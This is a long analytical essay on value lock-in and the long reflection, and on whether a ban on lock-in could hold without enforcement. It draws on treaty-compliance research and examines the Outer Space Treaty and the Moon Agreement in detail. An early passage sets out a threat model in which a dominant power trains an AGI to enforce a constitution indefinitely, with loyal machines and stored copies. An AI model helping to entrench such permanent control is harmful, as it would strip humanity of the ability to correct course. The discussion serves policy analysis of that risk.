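# What four voluntary restraint regimes show about forbidding value lock-in

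## Value lock-in and the problem of who would enforce a ban on it

Value lock-in is an event after which the powerful actors of a civilisation are very unlikely ever to hold values outside a narrow set. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to delay any such event until it has worked out what is worth pursuing, a period they call the long reflection. They worry that a civilisation could survive for millions of years and spend all of them pursuing the wrong values. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people can substantially influence the long-term future by affecting how values, institutions and power become locked in, apart from anything they do to prevent catastrophes such as extinction.

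A delay of this kind amounts to a ban, and it would have to bind the strongest states and companies, which no existing body can compel. The nearest evidence on whether they might comply anyway comes from past restraint regimes, which are treaties, rules or shared pledges in which actors agree not to do something they could do. The most useful comparisons are regimes that had little or no means of punishing a member that broke the rule.

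### What counts as lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define global value lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. Under their definition, lock-in happens at a given time if two conditions hold. Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside the subset. "Very unlikely" means very unlikely in the judgement of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course. The lock-in need not last forever. Millions of years are enough if it substantially affects how valuable the future is.

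Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on deciding who could make the change and what options they have. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a case that is hard to classify under this definition, in which rulers could change their society at any time but never will. The outcome is as settled as it would be if change were impossible.

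The before-and-after definition has its own problems. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument. It would also be hard to write into a legal rule, because nobody has specified how large a drop in uncertainty must be before it counts as lock-in.

MacAskill's main example is a constitution that AI systems enforce indefinitely. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues take to mean AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Suppose that after AGI arrives, one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI govern or builds all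 military and police machines to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI where the text is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. From time to time, it reloads the original version to check whether the working systems, which have gone on learning, still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the text, as the US does today.

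Past regimes with similar ambitions ran into obstacles that this arrangement would remove. Leaders died and their successors thought differently, soldiers refused orders, and foreign armies intervened, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. An AGI does not age, machines built to be loyal would not refuse orders, and a power that already dominated the world would have no foreign rival strong enough to overthrow it.

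This is a claim about feasibility, and it assumes that developers will learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, a problem that Finnveden and colleagues describe as unsolved. If it is solved, they are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because one that accepted complete stagnation would face few pressures to change. They suggest a probability of at least 20% that a trillion-year version is feasible. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs and nations are already roughly immortal and that their values often change greatly, while software, which never dies, "consistently rots". His examples show that immortality alone does not produce stable values. They are less relevant to a system that its owners periodically compare with a preserved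 original, because no firm or nation has ever been able to check itself in that way.

Other proposed routes to value lock-in include the first groups to settle distant star systems holding them indefinitely, rulers living for extremely long times, people designing successors who share their values, and individuals modifying their own minds so that a chosen belief can never change.

### The long reflection

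Ord sets out the proposal in *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes at length. He proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. The long reflection would come next, and only then would humanity set about achieving its potential. Humanity could act before philosophers finish their work, but it would need enough confidence in the broad shape of the goal before each bold step that could fix a substantial part of the future, such as genetically improving human biology.

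MacAskill's version is more expansive. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), a collection of early statements of the idea, includes an interview in which he imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with "as little locked in as possible" in the meantime. In another interview he mentions a million years. Aristotle was very able and morally serious but still defended slavery, so MacAskill argues that people today probably hold some view that their descendants will find just as abominable. A person might reasonably reflect for a while before committing to a career, and MacAskill thinks 10,000 years is a comparable pause for a civilisation that could last for billions of years. He calls it reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it, even if there are moral truths for the AI to find. In an interview with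 Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he still argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses forever, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see.

The proposal needs everyone who could lock in their values to refrain from doing so. If one actor imposes its values on the world in year 200, the conclusions that the rest of humanity reaches in year 10,000 will have no effect. Lock-in within a single country would do less damage at first, but MacAskill notes that it could become lasting and global if that country later dominated the others, and that it would matter even if the country only kept a stable share of world power. Most agreements can survive a few cheats. A fishing quota does some good when nine fleets in ten respect it, but a ban on value lock-in could fail completely if one sufficiently strong member broke it once.

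### Why nobody could enforce the ban

Some actors would gain by moving first. Temptation here means what an actor would gain by breaking a rule while others keep it, and defection means breaking the rule, or leaving it in order to do what it forbids. An actor need not be unusually wicked to be tempted, because continued power helps people protect whatever they value. MacAskill observes that declining to lock in one's values can even look irresponsible. A liberal government has reason to fear that fascists will one day take over, and a fascist government has reason to fear liberal democracy. Material gains add to the temptation. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill estimates that resources within the solar system could give whoever seized them roughly a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. A country with a brief technological lead could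 turn it into permanent superiority without fighting anyone.

A first mover would not need to achieve full lock-in at once. MacAskill describes a government that can keep itself in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the decisive breach of a ban could look like an ordinary attempt to stay in office.

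The actors might all prefer that everyone hold back and still fail to achieve it. MacAskill discusses this difficulty in a related case, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development when AI begins to improve itself very quickly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If one side slows down, the other can race ahead and hope to overtake it before being found out. MacAskill is still fairly hopeful, because he thinks that most leaders would dislike a very rapid transformation, that spying would soon expose a cheat, and that the two countries would be playing the game repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier. His hope depends on each side being able to respond after a breach.

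Within a country, courts backed by police usually resolve such a dilemma, but great powers have no equivalent authority above them. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto coercive measures against itself. Governments can restrain companies, but a government that expects to share in the gains has little reason to do so. Enforcement, meaning penalties that a regime or an authority above its members can impose, is therefore weakest against the actors most capable of lock-in.

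One could try to create the missing authority, but a body able to stop the United States or China from locking in the future could also do so itself. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describing a "lock-in paradox" in which humanity has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Ord warns that a world government with a single point of control could bring global totalitarianism or make bad values permanent, and he guesses that a bare minimum of binding international constraints would be safer. Stocker (2021) argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that merely reaching existential security might take a global government or a dominant state, and that setting one up would be the sort of momentous, perhaps irreversible decision that the reflection was supposed to come before. Hanson thinks that central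 powers strong enough to limit competition between nations would probably bring values to a standstill sooner than competition would.

Two proposals try to solve this problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, and then give those systems the military means to enforce it. Such an institution could in principle protect the process of deliberation and remain open to its results. But it would have the same parts as the AI-enforced constitution and would differ only in what its designers told it to protect. MacAskill suggests making new institutions expire unless their members renew them. He cites Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, its members opened talks on permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect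 four years later. The temporary start helped to bring in countries other than the United States. An expiry date is a sensible precaution, but a weak one against an authority that can use its first term to secure a second, which is the process MacAskill himself describes.

### Hanson's objection and the replies to it

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson (2021) rejects the long reflection altogether. He observes that irreversible change is common. Within a few decades, many small local choices in the same direction add up to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost. (The rebuilding of cities around the car would be an example.) Preventing all such change for centuries would require someone to supervise ordinary life far more closely than is needed to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. He thinks coordination on that scale would amount to world government.

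He adds that people living through the pause would grow used to a static world of debate, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, and the pause for reflection would itself become a form of value lock-in.

Defenders of the long reflection answered Hanson on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. They mainly replied that the ban can be much narrower than he supposes. Society could still make changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as it refused those that are irreversible even in principle and kept some commitment to seeking the truth. One participant objected that this distinction fails, because with enough effort and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Other defenders argued that even an endless reflection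 would be better than alternatives such as the destruction of humanity by AI or a drift of values under economic pressure. That comparison is weaker than it seems because, as a critic in the thread noted, Ord places the reflection after humanity has dealt with most foreseeable dangers of this kind, so the reflection cannot also be the means of dealing with them.

Hanson's argument is strong against a reflection that forbids every change too hard to undo. It is much weaker against a ban on a short list of acts, such as giving an AGI the power to enforce a constitution forever, and Ord's preference for minimal constraints suggests something closer to the short list. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. But even the narrow ban depends on the consent of whoever would gain most from breaking it. Another participant in the thread doubted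 that anyone could hold back a technology that people want for strong selfish reasons, and gave the example of a ban on extending life beyond 120 years while research on Alzheimer's disease continues. The same participant thought delay was more realistic for technologies that are very expensive and offer individuals no clear benefit, a conjecture that can be tested against historical cases.

### Four restraints with little enforcement

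The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as national territory. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance. In the recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75, molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until the hazards had been assessed. The commercial whaling moratorium, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982, set commercial catch limits at zero but let members lawfully opt out.

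These four regimes are worth studying because their enforcement was weak. Studying a rule that police and courts uphold mostly teaches us about police and courts, and a ban on value lock-in would have neither. Where members kept a rule that nobody could make them keep, they had other reasons to comply. Perhaps a funder or a trading partner imposed its own penalties, or scientists cared about their standing with colleagues, and some of these pressures might be available again. The comparison is limited because none of the four regimes required a great power to give up a chance at permanent control of the future. Before crediting any regime with success, we also need to rule out the possibility that its members never much wanted to do what it forbade.

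## How to tell restraint from a lack of temptation

An actor has reason to keep a rule when breaking it would cost more than it brings in. Call the gain from a breach G, the chance that others find out p, and the loss they would then impose L. The actor may also bear some cost, C, whether or not anyone finds out, because a breach would violate its own laws or trouble its leaders' consciences. It keeps the rule if

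G < pL + C.

Suppose that G is 100, L is 300 and C is 10. The right-hand side exceeds 100 only if p, the chance of detection, is above 0.3. At 0.25 it is 85, so the actor gains by breaching. Better inspection could raise p enough to deter the actor, but only because L is large. If L were 90 or less, even certain detection would not deter the actor, and if nobody would respond to a breach, p would make no difference.

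Now suppose that G is 5 for another actor. This actor complies without inspectors or penalties, because C alone outweighs the gain. An observer who sees only that both actors kept the rule cannot tell which one gave up something it wanted and which had almost nothing to give up. The letters stand for each actor's own estimates, and nobody can put shame and lost trade on one exact scale. The inequality is still useful for asking which term led an actor to comply.

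States, funders or markets outside the regime may impose the loss, and rivals may retaliate in kind. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it attacks. Such threats work only if both states care enough about the future and expect to go on dealing with each other. Reputation can have a similar effect. In one line of research that Simmons (1998) reviews in *Compliance with International Agreements*, states keep their word because they expect to lose more in the long run by breaking it than they would gain at once.

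A treaty can also raise L without containing any penalty, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance*. Without the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, a Soviet missile defence would have drawn a limited American response, perhaps a matching system. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and endangered cooperation for a long time.

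### Compliance, effect and endurance

People who say that a rule held may mean that members complied with it, that members behaved differently because of it, or that it lasted. One can be true without the others. If Switzerland and Austria promised each other not to build aircraft carriers, both would comply fully, but the promise would have no effect. Someone who drives at 80 miles an hour instead of 100 because the limit is 70 breaks the rule but is still affected by it.

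How long a rule lasts is no better a measure of its effect, since a rule may last because it requires little or because members ignore it. A short-lived rule has not necessarily failed either, because some restraints, like the recombinant DNA pause, are temporary by design, and ending one after a review may be part of the plan.

Simmons also distinguishes compliance from effectiveness in the sense of whether an agreement solves the problem that prompted it. Every member might comply with a pollution limit so lax that pollution hardly changes. A ban on value lock-in would above all have to change the behavior of the few actors capable of lock-in.

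### The case for a general habit of compliance

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes sympathize with this view, but they know of nobody who has supplied evidence for it and doubt that anyone easily could. They ask how Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should be weighed against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Simmons finds it far from clear what the denominator of a compliance rate would be. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopt a general propensity to comply as a working assumption, which they find more useful than the opposite for anyone trying to improve compliance.

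They find it plausible for several reasons. Governments have limited time for decisions, so they tend to follow an established rule instead of recalculating its costs and benefits each week. Officials work by routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Treaty negotiations, which can last for years and involve many agencies, let each state shape the text to its interests and sometimes revise its view of those interests. States also feel some obligation to obey the law. In the inequality, careful drafting keeps G low, while routine and a sense of duty raise C.

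Chayes and Chayes think states seldom fall short of their treaty commitments out of deliberate defiance. The text may be ambiguous, the government may be unable to control the power stations and drivers whose emissions it has promised to cut, or the required changes may take time. On this view, the natural remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and greater transparency, while sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value. Political scientists call this position the managerial school because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage.

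Ambiguity can also allow less innocent behaviour. When the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, Congress insisted that the tests conform to the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, which conscientiously checked each test against detailed internal rules. But the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted similar Soviet tests. The officials took their legal obligation seriously while helping their government get as much as possible of what it wanted.

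Chayes and Chayes also cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment became inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes take this small number as a sign that wilful violation is rare, but it could equally be low because treaties seldom required the United States to do anything it strongly disliked.

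### Depth and the selection problem

That possibility is the basis of the main reply to the managerial school, by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent and a rival district has not. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in each district, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals waste money. She overlooks the likelihood that orchestras with little time to rehearse chose easier music.

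States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to violate constantly. The treaties available for study are therefore a biased sample of those that states might have made, which is called the selection problem. High compliance with existing treaties might mean that states would keep any treaty without enforcement, or that they sign only treaties that need little enforcement.

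To tell restraint from a lack of temptation, one has to account for a rule's depth, which is how much it changes what members would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe what they would otherwise have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the earlier trend. They admit that both methods are crude.

The paper illustrates why deeper cuts need longer punishment with an example of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent when they do not cooperate. A treaty cuts both tariffs equally, and either country can answer a breach by returning to the old tariffs for a fixed number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 percent. Under the paper's assumed payoffs, even a threat to abandon the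 treaty forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The limit arises because the countries value each period's payoff at 95 percent of the one before. Losing one unit in every future period is therefore as bad as losing 19 units today (0.95 divided by 0.05). If a country can gain more than 19 times the treaty's per-period benefit by cheating for one period, the threat to abandon the treaty is too small to deter it. Any deeper cut would need another penalty.

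Some arms control agreements did not require much self-denial. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those already under construction. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent by 1985.

Later treaties went deeper. A 1987 treaty eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and START, in 1991, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements without enforcement provisions exist, but they question how deep these treaties were, because the comparison is with the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. This objection is stronger for START than for the 1987 treaty, which the two governments concluded while the Soviet Union was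 still intact.

Their most instructive case is oil pollution from tankers, which the managerial school also cites in support of its own view. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Inspectors could now see whether a ship had the equipment, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Easier detection and the much higher cost of a breach probably both mattered.

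Members of the world trade regime also strengthened enforcement as they accepted deeper obligations in the 1990s. Previously, a state accused of a violation could veto retaliation, but the members made retaliation close to automatic. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper obligations without this change.

### How far the selection argument reaches

Chayes and Chayes partly anticipated this objection. They accept that governments may refuse strict rules when they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators may then settle for something looser. But they think a loose agreement can still lead to increasingly serious efforts. The ozone regime fits this description, since its members tightened the 1987 Montreal Protocol three years later. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the original protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were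 already prepared to make, but that describes only the regime's beginning. However, a regime can tighten gradually only if it survives its weak early years, and a ban on lock-in might not if a single breach is enough to defeat it.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein's work on selection bias, argues that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. It may attract states that already lean towards compliance and then hold them to it when they are tempted to stop. Selection therefore does not prove that treaties have no effect.

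Downs and colleagues make a large concession in saying that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Such changes can make a forbidden act less attractive, so that a deep rule no longer needs much punishment behind it. But they complain that governments know little about how to cause these changes deliberately, and know more about penalties.

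Deep and lasting bans may also be scarce because states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, which is a separate problem from cheating. Fearon shows that the longer states expect a deal to last, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms. A long future together therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, even though it also makes the agreement easier to enforce. A ban meant to last for centuries would face this difficulty in an extreme form.

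### What the measured effects of treaties suggest

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to settle part of the question statistically in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact numerically. Only 82 went into the pooled analysis because, as a team member explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, the others did not report their results in enough detail. The review excluded two-country treaties, so it does not cover agreements like SALT and START.

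Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. For example, countries tended to have more child labour after joining the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, possibly because repressive governments won diplomatic credit for signing it and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

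The team also compared treaty designs in these five less successful fields. In their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with greater effectiveness, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. The inequality suggests one explanation: transparency raises p, but a higher p achieves little when L is close to zero. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they had planned to examine enforcement from the start, so they did not come across this pattern by accident.

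Treaties from larger negotiating forums also tended to do less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that shallow treaties result when negotiators weaken a text until every country can accept it.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into legal force. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that successful treaties work mainly by changing norms and expectations. Penalties don't easily explain this timing, because they normally apply only once a treaty is in force. States may adjust early because they expect penalties later, or the treaties with penalties may differ from the rest in some other way.

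Governments decide which treaties to join and where to accept sanctions, and they may accept sanctions mostly where they already intend to comply. Treaties with sanctions would then succeed more often even if the sanctions had no effect. Failing to measure an effect also doesn't show that there was none, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to tell. The effect is probably hardest to detect for bans on rare and secret acts, such as building a prohibited weapon, which don't produce yearly figures as trade does.

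Comparing treaty designs may also miss much of the pressure that states face. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised, and they cite American laws that threaten penalties against countries undermining fishery and wildlife agreements. A regime with no sanctions in its text can still have a large L if an outside power is willing to impose them. The 2022 results are a good reason to expect little from a ban without penalties, but identifying and explaining the exceptions requires looking at particular regimes.

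### What to ask of each regime

To judge whether a rule restrained anyone, we first need to estimate how tempted they were to do what it forbids. The best evidence is what actors were doing or planning before the rule, what comparable actors outside it did, and how members behaved when the forbidden act became easier or more valuable. If nobody in 1967 had a use for territory on the Moon, years of compliance with the Outer Space Treaty are weak evidence that the treaty could withstand a real incentive to claim some.

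The next question is who could see a breach and, more importantly, whether a would-be violator expected them to notice. In some settings, colleagues, rival intelligence services or customers may notice more than formal inspectors would.

Somebody must also be able and willing to punish the violations they detect. The power to punish adds little to L if nobody expects a government to use it. Between the world wars, Japan repeatedly broke the naval treaty that limited its warships. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

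Finally, a regime's compliance record depends on whether its members were allowed to leave. The 1972 missile defence treaty let parties withdraw, and a state that withdraws lawfully has not violated the treaty. An exit clause can therefore leave a record with no violations even though the restraint has ended, and it lets a tempted member avoid part of the loss that an open breach would bring. The clause may also be why that member joined, in which case a stricter treaty would have bound only the states that least needed restraining.

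## The Outer Space Treaty: a ban agreed before there was much to gain

The Outer Space Treaty binds every spacefaring state, and no party has claimed sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, even though the treaty has no way of punishing violators. But for most of the treaty's life, states had little to gain from such a claim, so this record is limited evidence that a ban on value lock-in would hold. The incentive has started to grow because governments and companies now want some of the same places near the Moon's south pole, and they disagree about what counts as "appropriation".

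### What the treaty forbids and allows

Governments signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force that October. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* calls it the second "nonarmament" treaty, after the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Its seventeen short articles are in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Article II, a single sentence, bans taking territory anywhere in outer space, including the Moon and the planets. It rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or in any other way.

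A formal claim of sovereignty would be easy to detect, because its purpose is to tell other states to obey or keep out. Appropriation by use or occupation is much harder to identify, because the treaty doesn't define "appropriation", "use" or "occupation". The ban covers everything beyond the Earth, including planets around other stars, so some writers have looked to it as a barrier against lock-in by whoever settles space first.

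Article I, however, leaves all states free to explore and use outer space and to enter every area of a celestial body, although their activities must be for the benefit of all countries. A state may therefore use the Moon but may not acquire any of it by doing so. A research station that stands for a year is plainly a use. If it stood for fifty years on the only good site in the region, and its owner asked everyone else to land elsewhere, it would be hard to distinguish from ownership. The treaty contains no test for when use becomes ownership.

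Article VI makes it harder for a government to get around the ban by acting through a company. States are responsible for the space activities of their private firms as well as their own agencies, and must authorise and continually supervise what those firms do. An American entrepreneur, Dennis Hope, has sold deeds to plots on the Moon since 1980 on the theory that the treaty binds only nations, but no government recognises the deeds. A title has little value if no state will uphold it, and a state that did uphold one would have to explain how this differed from national appropriation.

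Article XVI lets any party withdraw a year after giving written notice, though no state is known to have done so. A government that wanted to annex part of the Moon could therefore withdraw first and then make its claim without violating the treaty. Other states might argue that the ban has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they belong to a treaty, but no court has settled the point.

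The treaty has no inspectorate, no court of its own and no penalties. Under Article XII, parties must open their stations and vehicles on the Moon to one another's representatives, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice, but only a state that can reach the Moon can use this right of inspection. Article IX provides for consultations when one state's plans might harmfully interfere with another's activities. If a state consults and then carries on, the treaty provides no further remedy, and any penalty would have to come from governments acting on their own.

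### Why both superpowers wanted it

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Over the next decade, parts of the US Air Force hoped to make space a new military high ground. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, traces how diplomats and civilian officials gradually prevailed over them. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution rejecting sovereignty over celestial bodies in 1961 and unanimously adopted a fuller declaration in 1963, but these resolutions lacked the force of a treaty. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly that a treaty on the Moon would be needed within a few years. Within six weeks, a Soviet probe had made the first soft landing there, and State Department officials began to worry that astronauts would reach the Moon before a treaty was finished.

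President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and the two delegations submitted their drafts on 16 June. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides agreed on about 80 per cent of the content when talks began in July. Both drafts ruled out national appropriation.

Neither side knew who would reach the Moon first, which helps explain this early agreement. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first human into space, while the United States was spending heavily to land the first crew. In 1966 both had to accept that they might lose the race, so both had good reason to want a rule that would stop the winner from excluding everyone else. If the talks had begun in 1970, when American crews had landed and no Soviet crew had, the United States would have had more to give up. This explanation is partly an inference about motives, but a State Department position paper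 did warn that territorial claims would restrict the freedom to reach and explore celestial bodies.

The same paper warned that claims would extend existing conflicts into space. Competing for lunar land could have forced each side to occupy and perhaps defend territory, at enormous expense, when neither had any immediate use for it. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, also pressed for a quick treaty partly to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War.

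Loose wording also helped, since neither government had to decide in advance what it might later want to do. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move* argues that the powers chose ambiguity deliberately, to constrain each other while keeping their own options open. It offers little evidence from the negotiations, and some of the vagueness may reflect how little anyone knew. In 1957 the US Navy's chief lawyer compared writing space law to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform.

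The hardest bargaining concerned inspection and ground stations. The Americans wanted full access to installations on the Moon at all times. The Soviet delegation would accept only reciprocal visits, and the Americans feared that Moscow might inspect no one else's bases and then claim that no one could inspect its own. The Soviets also demanded that any country that let one party to the treaty build a satellite-tracking station on its soil offer every other party the same access. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which already had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. In September the Soviet Union dropped this demand, and in return the United States accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice.

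The negotiators therefore weakened verification to settle a dispute unrelated to territory. They were able to do so because nobody expected a country to annex the Moon in secret. The General Assembly approved the text unanimously, and the US Senate voted 88 to 0 for ratification, which suggests that few senators thought the country was giving up anything it badly wanted.

### The record on territorial claims

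Between 1969 and 1972 the United States landed six crews on the Moon while no other country could land one. It planted flags but claimed no territory. In 1969 Congress wrote into NASA's funding law that the flag was a symbolic gesture of national pride and not a declaration of sovereignty. The Soviet Union, and later China, India and Japan, landed robotic craft without making claims either.

The most direct challenge came from countries with no rockets that could reach the orbit they claimed. In the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976, eight equatorial states, including Colombia, Ecuador, Kenya and Indonesia, each claimed sovereignty over the part of the geostationary orbit above their own territory as a natural resource. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, moves in step with the Earth's rotation and stays over one spot, which makes the orbit valuable for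 communications.

Ecuador and several of the others were already parties to the treaty, so they had to explain why Article II did not apply. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity, and that it need not be part of outer space because nobody had agreed on where outer space begins. Other governments rejected this, and satellite operators went on using the orbit without asking the equatorial states for permission. Those states did gain something indirectly in 1988, when the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates orbital positions, reserved at least one position for every member country in certain frequency bands. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as national territory, but this has no practical effect.

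The claim's failure is weak evidence that the treaty is strong. The claimants could neither occupy the orbit nor remove anyone else's satellites from it, and the states that could do so lost nothing by ignoring the claim. A ban on lock-in would instead have to hold back strong states when weaker ones objected.

### Restraint, or nothing worth taking

Several historians and political scientists think the treaty restrained almost nobody. As *The Province of All Mankind* recounts, Walter McDougall judged it "all show and no substance" as a way to make space a sanctuary, and he mocked the idea that without it armed astronauts would have fought a colonial war on the Moon. Everett Dolman saw it as a diplomatic manoeuvre that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion.

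Fifty years of compliance give us hardly any information about the penalty, L, that a claimant would have faced, because the gain from a claim, G in the previous section's inequality, was close to zero. Lunar land produced nothing that anyone could sell, and a state could win prestige by landing there without owning any of it. The treaty also had little depth on this point. Both superpowers had already backed resolutions against sovereignty, and neither is known to have abandoned a plan to annex lunar territory because of the treaty.

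States had a stronger temptation to evade the treaty's rules on weapons, and their record there is less reassuring. Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the treaty, the Soviet military successfully tested a system designed to send a nuclear warhead partway round the Earth to its target. The American government later accepted that such tests did not breach the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union thus complied with the wording of the ban while developing a weapon very similar to the kind it prohibited.

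Even so, a shallow rule can have effects that compliance figures don't measure. Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor, suggests in McGill's *After Artemis II* (2026) that the principles agreed in the early 1960s made the space race a contest to reach the Moon first rather than to claim it first. If so, they may have spared the superpowers a race for territory that neither wanted but either could have started out of fear of the other. A rule can do this without punishment if all the actors would rather avoid such a race and mainly need to know that the others will stay out of it too.

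The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, went further than the Outer Space Treaty, and far fewer states joined it. It treats the Moon and its natural resources as the common heritage of mankind, and it bars any state, company or person from owning resources while they are still in place. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties are to set up an international regime to govern it and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy (2023), in *The Artemis Accords*, counted eighteen parties in March 2023, none of them a spacefaring nation, compared with 112 for the Outer Space Treaty.

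The two agreements came from the same UN committee only twelve years apart and dealt with the same place, which makes them unusually easy to compare. States joined the one that required them to give up little and stayed out of the one that might have required them to give up a lot, which fits the selection argument Downs and colleagues make about treaties in general. *The Province of All Mankind* attributes the later agreement's failure to the United States and the Soviet Union, because both insisted on a right to exploit the Moon's resources.

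The two treaties differed in more than depth. The Moon Agreement left the mining regime to later negotiations, so a government that joined could not know what it would owe. By 1979 everyone also knew which countries could reach the Moon, so the countries likely to pay knew who they were. A benefit-sharing rule might have been easier to agree on in 1966, when both superpowers were unsure of their prospects, though mining was then so remote that few governments would have bothered to negotiate one.

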